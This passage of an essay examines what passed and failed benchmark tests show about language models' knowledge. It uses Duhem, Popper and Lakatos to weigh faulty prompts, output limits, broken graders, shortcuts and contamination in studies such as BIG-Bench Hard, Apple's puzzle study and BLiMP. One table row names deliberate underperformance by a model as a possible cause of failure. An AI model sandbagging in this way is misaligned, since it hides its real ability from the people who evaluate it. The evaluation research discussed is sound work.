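¬K ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ

At least one of the premises is false, but logic does not tell us which.

Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus did not follow the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that astronomers already knew every planet large enough to affect the calculation. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that place. Mercury did not follow its calculated path either, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion with a new theory of gravity. The same kind of failed prediction was due to a wrong auxiliary assumption in the case of Uranus and to Newton's theory itself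 in the case of Mercury.

W. V. Quine took the argument further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that people can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, including their logic. Tests of language models raise only Duhem's more modest point. Popper answered that point by arguing that investigators can provisionally treat some premises as background knowledge, as long as they are willing to test these too when somebody questions them.

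Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, applies the same reasoning to neural networks. He argues that test results tell us about a network's competence only if we have well-supported assumptions about the test, the conditions and the network itself. A typical test of a language model depends on at least six assumptions:

| Assumption | How a model that has the knowledge can fail if the assumption is false |
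|---|---|
| The instructions made the task clear | The model solves a different problem from the one the tester meant |
| The prompt suited the task | The prompt demands an immediate answer to a problem that takes several steps |
| The answer fitted the output limit | The program cuts the answer off before the end |
| The problem had a solution | No answer could have been right |
| The scoring was right | The marking program rejects a correct answer |
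| The model tried | The model declines to answer, or underperforms deliberately |

### A prompt that leaves no room for working

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of these tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater, a set now known as BIG-Bench Hard. The usual prompt for these tasks included a few sample questions with their answers. Suzgun and colleagues added the reasoning that led to each answer. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, leads the model to write out its own reasoning before answering.

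One of the tasks, Web of Lies, gives the model a chain of statements like "Ann tells the truth. Ben says Ann lies. Cara says Ben tells the truth", and asks whether the last person tells the truth. With the usual prompt, Google's PaLM models scored about 50 per cent whatever their size, no better than guessing. With the new prompt, the smallest model scored about 45 per cent and the largest nearly 100 per cent.

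The questions and the models' weights had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the prompt. The prompt did not give the answers away, because the smallest model had the same prompt and still did no better than chance. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence that the largest model could not solve these problems. They do support the narrower claim that it could not solve them when it had to answer at once. A model that writes out its reasoning does far more computation before it answers, so its success does not contradict this narrower claim.

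With chain-of-thought prompts, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks but still fell short on the other 13. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) cites work in which telling a model to "think step by step", without giving it sample questions, made it do well on whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems that it otherwise failed.

### People who had practised and a model that had not

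A claim that models do worse than people also assumes that both were tested under similar conditions. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) studied sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the cat near the trees fears are asleep". To get the verbs right, a reader must match "fears" with "cat" and "are" with "dogs", despite the other nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that models like GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, are fundamentally worse than people at handling long nested sentences.

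But as Millière points out, the people in the experiment had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while GPT-2 got the test sentences with no preparation. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2023), Andrew Lampinen made up for this by giving models a short prompt with examples, and they did better than the people had, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

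Lampinen's result refutes the general claim that transformers, the type of model GPT-2 is, cannot match people on these sentences. But he used much larger models than GPT-2, so his result does not show that GPT-2 would have done well with the same prompt. To find out, somebody would have to give GPT-2 the same examples.

### Impossible puzzles and very long answers

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long working before they answer. They tested the models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually larger, and used a simulator to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller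 one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached that size, despite having plenty of room to write more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

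Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were mostly at fault. The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The Apple researchers used this boat for six or more pairs and counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

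Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. With a boat for four, which is enough to get any number of pairs across, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

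Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of their paper. They pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can cross in 11 moves. Lawsen's objection does not explain those failures. But Gemini had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs. The failure at three pairs therefore seems specific to the models Apple tested, rather than common to reasoning models in general.

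Lawsen's other main objection concerned the length of the answers. Apple allowed its main models at most 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen estimated that writing down one move takes about ten. This gives the following lengths for the shortest solution, leaving out any working:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
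| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 disks within the output limit, so failures at that size are no evidence of what the model knows. Apple removed all sizes above 12 from the later version of its paper. But Lawsen acknowledges that the solution for eight disks takes up only a small part of the limit, and that most models' accuracy had already collapsed by then.

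Lawsen also asked four models to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The programs were nearly always correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. The Apple researchers replied that such programs are well known and probably in the models' training data, so asking for one would be a weak test of reasoning. A correct program is good evidence that a model knows the method, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake. "The model can solve the Tower of Hanoi" can mean either, and the two sides were partly arguing about different claims.

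In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding a reasonably short solution is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. Lawsen suspects that models wasted effort looking for the shortest solution. This is plausible, but Lawsen did not rerun the test with a corrected prompt.

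### Correct programs marked as wrong

Scoring mistakes can be hard to notice because a correct answer marked wrong looks like an ordinary failure. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, gives a model a report of a fault in real software, and the model has to change the code to repair it. Automatic tests then check whether the repair works, but these tests can be unfair. For example, one might require a function to have a particular name that the report never mentioned.

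SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human programmers checked, partly to remove unfair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores instead of lowering them as faulty tests do.

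The share of faulty tests is probably lower in the full set of 500 problems, since OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed. Even so, 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined is 82 with faulty tests. If the tests for the other 418 were all sound, a model that solved every problem correctly could still score as low as 83.6 per cent. A developer whose model scores in the eighties therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether the model can still improve.

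OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in 2026 and judged about 30 per cent of its tasks to be broken. A broken task can raise a score as well as lower it, because tests that are too lenient accept repairs that do not work. Scoring errors are easy to correct once someone finds them, because the tester can fix the tests and mark the model's old answers again.

### Telling a good excuse from a bad one

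The claim that a model has the knowledge becomes unfalsifiable in practice if researchers blame every failure on the prompt, the scoring or something else, as enough cases like these may tempt them to do.

Popper's rule against ad hoc rescue allows people to protect a theory with a new auxiliary assumption only if the assumption makes the whole system easier to refute. Le Verrier met this condition when he proposed an unknown planet to explain Uranus's orbit, because he said where to look, and an empty patch of sky would have counted against his proposal. Saying only that something must be disturbing Uranus would also have saved Newton's theory, but astronomers could not have predicted anything from it.

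Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked with Popper in London, thought that this rule meant judging theories over too short a time. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he imagines a planet that leaves the path predicted by Newton's theory. A physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling it. Astronomers build a larger telescope and find nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust hides the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each suggestion can be tested, but the physicist never treats a failed test as a refutation of Newton's theory.

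Lakatos therefore judged a series of defences as a whole. The series is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that the previous one did not, and at least some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the new versions only explain failures that have already happened. In his story, finding the dust cloud would have been a major success for Newton's theory, but one failed search after another makes the defence degenerate. Lakatos did not say how long people may go on defending a degenerating theory, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the standard does not rule out any defence.

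A test of a language model is usually easy to repeat, so defenders have less reason to ask for patience. The tester can correct the assumption that supposedly caused the failure and rerun the test with everything else unchanged. The excuse explains the failure if the model now succeeds, but not if it fails as before. By this standard, the prompt was a good excuse for the largest PaLM model's failures on Web of Lies.

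Correcting a test may help the model too much, for instance by giving away part of the answer, so the tester should check that a model known to lack the skill still fails the corrected test. If the prompt is misleading and the scoring is also wrong, correcting only one of them may not change the result. A defender can still argue that both are to blame, but should name them before the next test.

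### Testing the excuses for the Tower of Hanoi

The argument about Apple's puzzles shows how an excuse for a failed test can change after criticism. In an early draft of a reply, Lawsen assumed that models write out the complete list of moves again at each step, which would make them run out of room at about six or seven disks, roughly where the collapse began. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and the corrected limit is 12 or 13 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which repeated the test with Claude and DeepSeek models, reports that no answer was cut off.

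Lawsen kept the conclusion but changed the explanation, proposing that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This explanation is weaker than the original because it can fit a collapse at any number of disks, but it can still be tested. If a model merely stops early, the moves it does write should be correct, and it should solve the problem when asked for only a few moves at a time.

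The evidence is mostly against both. In Apple's tests, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a fixed number of moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, and made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the results were even worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing the puzzle. Stopping early may explain some answers, but it does not explain the collapse.

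Random sampling could also have caused the failures, since one wrong token can ruin a long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token. The model then collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, so random sampling was not the cause.

That result does not rule out small errors in the model's own calculations, which can make a wrong token the most likely one. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other moves. It completes the 31 moves for five disks about 73 per cent of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks about 8 per cent of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. Its accuracy on the whole puzzle collapses as disks are added, although its accuracy on each move stays the same.

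Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a more elaborate version of this idea. At each step in a long task, a model should attend to only a few of the earlier tokens, but in their account it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The resulting errors build up as the text gets longer, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. The errors are not independent, so the simple calculation above does not fit their data well. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers that they estimate for each model and prompt. These are r, which measures the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

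accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is almost perfect at 31 steps, 63 per cent at 100 steps, 14 per cent at 255 and about 1 per cent at 1,023.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they told the models exactly which disk to move at each step and numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and it followed the formula's curve. They conclude that the collapse came from small errors building up, not from a failure of reasoning. The good fit alone is only modest support for this, because many explanations could produce a similar curve. They also say that a different assumption about how quickly the errors grow fits the data about as well.

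When Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers, its accuracy did not follow the formula from Raju and Netrapalli's theory at all. They suggested that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would break one of the formula's assumptions. They then ran the test again with a prompt that made the model use one fixed method, and its accuracy followed the formula. Their explanation therefore passed a test that it could have failed, but this does not prove that the model had been switching methods before, since the new prompt also changed the task in other ways.

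They also reasoned from the theory that if models lose track of which tokens matter, labelling each digit with its position should help. With these labels, the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This successful new prediction makes their defence progressive in Lakatos's terms.

If accumulated errors are the problem, keeping each step separate should also help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request was for one move and contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The program requested each move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were unusually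 long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.

The voting matters enormously at this scale. If the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole puzzle without voting is practically zero. If wrong votes all go to the same rival move, the chance with voting is

(1 + (0.001/0.999)³)^(−1,048,575) ≈ 99.9 per cent.

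The errors seemed largely independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. A few moves in the full puzzle were harder, though, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

Asking for one move at a time with a fresh prompt seems to be what gets a model past eight disks, but nobody in these studies changed that alone while keeping the same model and instructions. Voting is probably not the reason. When Meyerson and colleagues measured single moves without voting, the error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 77 per cent of the time. Supplying the strategy is not enough either, since it did not help when Apple's researchers tried it.

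These results suggest that the models of 2025 could usually pick the right next move when they had the strategy and the current position, but that most could not write out a few hundred moves in a row without a mistake. The failures in Apple's study are good evidence of this difficulty with long sequences, but poor evidence that the models did not know how to solve the puzzle.

### Failures that good prompting does not remove

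Bowman writes that a model's failure at a task in one setting is not reliable evidence that it lacks the skill or knowledge, because rewording the task slightly often makes the model succeed consistently. He considers positive results on well-designed tests "much more reliable than negative results", but warns that one successful example, especially one picked out for a demonstration, is weak evidence of a general ability.

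Bowman also concedes that some failures are real. By 2023, models had failed at language and common-sense tasks in many sound studies, even though some of the tasks were quite simple and the researchers had tried in good faith to get good answers. He mentions that models seemed systematically weak at negation. One of the tasks he cites requires *modus tollens*, the form of inference on which Popper based his account of refutation.

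A defender of those models could still say that some untried prompt would have worked. But if researchers have already corrected the most likely faults in a test and the model keeps failing, the defender needs to name another fault and show that correcting it changes the result. How much each additional failure should lower our confidence is a question about probabilities. Even a failure that persists after these corrections applies only to the model that failed. Bowman points out that one model's consistent failure at a task is far from sufficient evidence that no other model can do it, and he saw little basis for predicting whether or when the weaknesses models had in 2023 would disappear.

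## Why a passed test does not by itself show knowledge

A correct answer proves only that a model produced that answer on that occasion. It shows that the model knows the answer only if nothing else could have produced it. Suppose a model that has the knowledge would pass the test. A failure then implies that the model lacks the knowledge, as long as the auxiliary assumptions hold. But inferring knowledge from a pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the pass may have had another cause.

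Teachers face the same problem. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of two students who pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. The marks don't show who cheated. To tell the students apart, the teacher has to find something on which they would differ, such as their answers to a new question.

When a language model passes a test, the usual explanations other than knowledge are shortcuts, contamination and help from the prompt. A shortcut is a way to pass a test without the knowledge the tester wants to measure. Contamination means that the training data contains test questions or their answers. Help from the prompt means that the tester's own text contains part of the answer.

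### Shortcuts in pictures and sentences

Cao's example appears in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply by the linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi's claim that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. The paper collects cases in which networks passed tests for the wrong reason. Some networks that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs were responding to rulers and surgical ink marks, which appeared in the pictures of cancers.

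In visual question answering, a model gets a picture, a question and four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. In an experiment by Chao and colleagues (2018), models scored 65.7 per cent on the normal task and 52.9 per cent when they got only the four answers. The models had learned which answers are more likely to be right whatever the question.

Kodner and colleagues conclude that most of the normal score must come from these regularities. That is slightly too strong, because the experiment shows only that a shortcut is enough to score 52.9 per cent. A model that has the picture may use it even on questions it could have answered without it. The experiment does raise the baseline from 25 to 52.9 per cent, which makes the normal score of 65.7 per cent much less impressive. Kodner and colleagues suggest that such regularities may also have helped GPT-4 on the multiple-choice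 entrance exam for American law schools, where OpenAI reported that it beat about 88 per cent of human candidates. They did not test this, but it could be tested in the same way, by giving the model the answer options without the questions.

Their main example is BLiMP, a widely used test of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

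BLiMP's subject-verb agreement items are meant to show whether a model has learned that agreement depends on sentence structure rather than word order. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of these items the subject stands directly before the verb, so the model does not need to connect distant words. The remaining third have another noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the subject is still the first noun in the sentence. A model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would therefore get every item right, even though the rule is wrong for English in general. A model following it would choose "Behind the houses a dog sleep" over "Behind the houses a dog sleeps", but BLiMP's agreement items contain no sentences like these.

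The same rule solves one of BLiMP's sets on words such as "himself" and "herself", and GPT-2 scores 100 per cent on that set. In another of these sets, a model can get nearly every item right by checking whether the verb after the pronoun ends in "-ing". It would miss only 13 items, in which the sentences labelled correct and incorrect are identical.

None of this shows that a model which passes BLiMP uses these rules. As Kodner and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have learned the grammar even though the test contains a shortcut. To find out, a tester needs items on which the grammar and the shortcut give different answers. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, describe a way to create them. Researchers first train a network to label sentences, using examples that fit two rules equally well. "The boy who hugged a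 cat is sneezing" is labeled 1, which could be because its main verb ends in "-ing" or because "the" comes before "a". They then test the network on "A boy who hugged the cat is sneezing", where the main verb still ends in "-ing" but "a" comes first. The network outputs 1 if it has learned the verb rule and 0 if it has learned the word-order rule.

### Simple programs that pass grammar tests

Researchers can also check what a score shows by giving the test to a program that certainly lacks the knowledge. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) did this for BLiMP and Zorro, a similar test with simpler words, in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. Their neural network was BabyBERTa, which other researchers had trained on about five million words of speech to and by young children.

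They trained two very simple models on the same speech. One predicts each word from the four words before it, and the other does the same with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Neither can represent sentence structure. Yet at least one beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on roughly a third of BLiMP's 67.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote simple rules by hand for each set. For one Zorro set, the rule is just to choose the sentence whose third word from the end is "the". For another, it is to choose the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". These rules scored 94 per cent on Zorro and 84 per cent on BLiMP, and solved 14 sets perfectly in each. Because the researchers looked at the test before writing the rules, the scores show only that shortcuts exist, not that a network would find them. The simple models are better evidence on that point because they learned from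 the same text as BabyBERTa and never saw the test.

They conclude that Zorro is a weaker test than BLiMP, partly because the word model scored 78.9 per cent on Zorro, while a similar model trained on far more text scored 60.5 per cent on BLiMP. But their results table gives the word model 63.4 per cent on Zorro and lists 78.9 per cent as BabyBERTa's score. If the table is right, this comparison provides much weaker evidence for the conclusion, although the hand-written rules still support it.

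As an alternative, they recommend sentences from a linguistics journal and a textbook, which many native speakers have rated for acceptability. The sentences come in groups of eight with the same structure but different words, so a system that responds to structure should rate all eight about the same. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a group, while the neural models' scores varied by between 0.451 and 0.554. But a simple model that predicts each word from just the previous two varied by 0.331, closer to the human figure than any network, which casts doubt on this measure as a way to tell networks from people. With a correction for sentence length and word frequency, the same simple model was also about as accurate as BabyBERTa.

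### Whether successes or failures tell us more

Bowman's view that positive results are more reliable than negative ones has a counterpart in his chapter with Alex Warstadt, which asks what children need to learn a language. Some linguists hold that children could not learn certain rules unless they were born with some knowledge of grammar. Researchers may not raise children without language to find out, but they can control what a network is trained on. For example, they could test whether a learner has to hear sentences with three nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", to get the last verb right. They would delete all such sentences from the training text and see whether the network learns the rule anyway.

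A success and a failure then support conclusions about children through parallel arguments:

| Step | If the network succeeds | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Result | It learned the rule without the deleted sentences | It did not learn the rule without them |
| Comparison | It had no other advantage that children lack | It had every other advantage that children have |
| Assumption | Additional advantages never make learning harder | Additional advantages never make learning harder |
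| Conclusion | Children could learn the rule without them too | Children could not learn the rule without them |

Warstadt and Bowman accept both arguments but prefer successes because the comparison in the first column is easier to arrange. Researchers can easily give a network fewer words than a child hears, but to give it everything a child has, they would have to supply sight, touch, tone of voice and years of conversation.

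Kodner and colleagues attribute a somewhat different argument to them. In this version, a success proves that at least one neural network can do the task, while a failure may be due either to a weakness that all neural networks share or to the current state of the technology. This argument compares one network with all networks, whereas the one in the table compares a network with a child.

The logic of the existence argument is correct, because "some network can do this" is an existential claim, which one example can prove. But Kodner and colleagues rightly object that a pass proves the claim only if the test can distinguish success from failure, and that BLiMP, which Warstadt helped create, often cannot.

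They also object that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with flight in birds and aeroplanes. This counts against inferring that a network works like a human mind because it behaves like one, but not against the claim that some network can do the task, by whatever mechanism. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that systems with the same behaviour may differ inside, but think that each further similarity in behaviour adds evidence of a shared mechanism.

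A network that passes a test by a shortcut has not learned the rule, so the argument about children can fail at its first step. The second step, which requires that the network have no advantage over a child, is also open to doubt. Warstadt and Bowman list working memory and numerical precision among a network's advantages over people. Kodner and colleagues point out that GPT-3 can use the last 2,000 or so tokens exactly, which nobody can do with speech. Networks also have built-in tendencies that researchers do not understand well. As Kodner and colleagues put it, adapting a phrase from earlier critics, "Ignorance of bias does not imply absence of bias." Giving a network less text removes one advantage, but researchers must still show that it has no others.

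Researchers also had few successes to argue from in 2022. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words before puberty. Models trained on that much text came within two percentage points of human accuracy in at most two of BLiMP's twelve categories, and a model trained on 30 billion words did so in six. The chapter therefore mainly explains what a future success would show. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that, if positive results count for more, the model that uses only the two previous words is as good a model of how children learn as BabyBERTa. But this objection applies only if BabyBERTa's score counts as a success, and on those sentences it was well below the human level.

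Kodner and colleagues argue that a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A good model of the human mind should behave as people do, so a network that does not, trained as it was, is not a good model. They call a negative result "proof positive" of this. The inference is valid, by *modus tollens*, but the phrase is too strong for tests with the faults they describe. A network may fail a BLiMP item because the supposedly correct sentence is wrong, or because it is odd, like "Sam ran around some glaciers". The conclusion also applies only to the particular network, as they acknowledge, so one failure does not settle claims about all networks, including Chomsky's claim that they cannot distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones.

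A child and a network may get the same verbs right but differ in their errors and the order in which they learn, which is evidence that they learned the verbs differently. Young children often say "feeled" instead of "felt". Such forms make up 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce in studies of English, German and Spanish. Children rarely make the opposite mistake, such as using "wang" as the past tense of "wing" by analogy with "sang", which happens in about 0.2 per cent of cases in English. According to Kodner and colleagues, networks have failed for decades to reproduce this difference, even when their overall accuracy was high. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues add that one network needed more than 3,000 verbs to learn to add "-ed", while children learn the rule when they know about 300.

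Whether a success or a failure is more informative depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that a network can learn a rule from a certain amount of text. A thousand successes on similar sentences add little support to the claim that a network has learned grammar as people do, but failure on a well-designed item can refute that claim.

### Familiar problems with new names and numbers

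Even a well-designed test can become useless once its questions are on the internet. Companies train models on large parts of the internet, so the training data may include the questions and their answers. Outsiders can rarely check, because most companies keep their training data private. Even with access to the data, a search for the exact wording would miss paraphrased or translated questions.

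A tester can check for memorisation by altering the problems. If a model has memorised that a question's answer is 42, it will fail when new numbers make the answer 57. A model that can do the calculation should do about equally well on the original and altered problems. This is the same idea as Harding and Sharadin's test of changing 23 to 24, applied to a whole benchmark.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The models of the time generally did worse when the numbers changed. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, cites this as evidence that performance collapses when only the names or numbers change, and that models retrieve answers instead of reasoning.

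This is an exaggeration for the stronger models. Some smaller models lost several percentage points, but GPT-4o scored about 95 per cent on both the original and the altered problems. That is good evidence that GPT-4o had not simply memorised the answers, since a model that had only memorised them would have failed nearly all the altered problems. Small drops are hard to interpret. With 100 problems, a model whose true accuracy is 95 per cent will often score two points higher or lower by chance, and larger numbers in the altered problems can make the arithmetic harder.

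Adding an irrelevant remark had the bigger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. With remarks like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent. A likely explanation is that the models use every number they are given, since school problems rarely include one that isn't needed. But children and hurried adults may make the same mistake, so people would need to be tested on the same problems to show whether models differ from them.

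In a later and more demanding test, *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 difficult competition problems so that they looked much the same but the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points. It still solved most of the rewritten problems, so memorised answers alone could not explain its performance. Huang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes apply a familiar method without checking that it fits. Changing only the numbers would not have revealed this, because the familiar method would still have worked.

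These results concern models from 2024 and early 2025. Within months, a newer model may overtake one that fails on altered problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that all AI systems struggled with simple school problems only five years earlier. The method stays useful longer than the results because testers can generate new versions of the problems for each new model, although the templates become less useful once developers start training on them.

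### Answers that come from the person asking

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions whose answers they did not know, it usually failed. It had been reacting to small movements that people unknowingly made when it reached the right number.

People can give a language model similar help without noticing. Suppose someone asks a question with four possible answers and writes "Are you sure?" after every wrong one. A model that guesses without repeating an answer will be right by its second attempt half the time and by its fourth every time. If the user shows only the final answer, the model will seem to have known it. Sample questions in a prompt can also help too much, for instance if the answer to all of them is "yes" and so is the answer to the real question.

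A tester can check for this by using the same prompt with a question that has a different answer, or by giving the prompt to a model known to lack the skill, such as the smallest PaLM model for Web of Lies. If the evidence is a conversation, other people need to see all of it, including the failed attempts.

Mossel points out that scientists who claim AI has made a scientific discovery usually do not publish their exchanges with the model, so readers can't tell which ideas came from the scientists. He adds that publishing one conversation may not be enough, because many products carry summaries from one chat into the next.

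### Whether claims of machine reasoning can be refuted

Mossel, a mathematician, asks whether language models used in science reason their way to new results or reproduce other people's work without credit, which he calls plagiarism. He argues that nobody can tell which while companies keep the training data and the conversations secret, and that claims of machine reasoning therefore fail Popper's criterion. He says a claim is refutable only if others are told enough to repeat the experiment.

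He mentions two obstacles besides contamination and help from the prompt. Companies keep changing their models, so even the original researchers may be unable to repeat a result. They also seldom report failed attempts, or what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. He proposes that anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system should publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model with its weights, and all prompts and replies. He considers the data perhaps the most important. He notes that none of the major commercial models meet this demand, though IBM's Granite models do.

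Mossel's use of Popper is too strict, since Popper asked only that a statement be testable in principle. Mossel's test for reasoning asks whether anyone can point to a near-duplicate of the output in the training data. The claim "There is no near-duplicate of this proof in the training data" is falsifiable, because a single document would contradict it. Secrecy about the training data makes the claim hard to test in practice, as distance once did for claims about the far side of the Moon.

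The accusation of plagiarism is even harder to falsify. "The model copied this from somewhere" is an existential claim, so when a search of published work finds nothing, a critic can always say that the source was in training data that nobody outside the company has seen. Opening the data would help both sides. Because the data is finite, a complete search could settle the matter if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a near-duplicate.

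Checking the training data for a near-duplicate is also an imperfect test of reasoning. A model might work out a proof itself even though the same proof was in its training data. It might also produce a proof with no near-duplicate by joining pieces from several papers, which fits neither of Mossel's two accounts well. Mossel is still right that, in practice, outsiders without the data and the conversations cannot run a test that would probably expose a false claim of reasoning.

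### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They concern 372 open problems, from a list of about 4,000 that the company had given the model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

Some of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues say that 42 per cent of the results have a complete Lean proof, although Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts only 127 of the 372, or 34 per cent. A wrong proof does not pass such a check, however convincing it sounds, so there is no shortcut like "agree with the leftmost noun" to exploit. The remaining risk is that the statement in Lean differs from the problem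 mathematicians wanted to solve. A slightly wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match. They are less worried about the most famous result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function and the distribution of prime numbers, because its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

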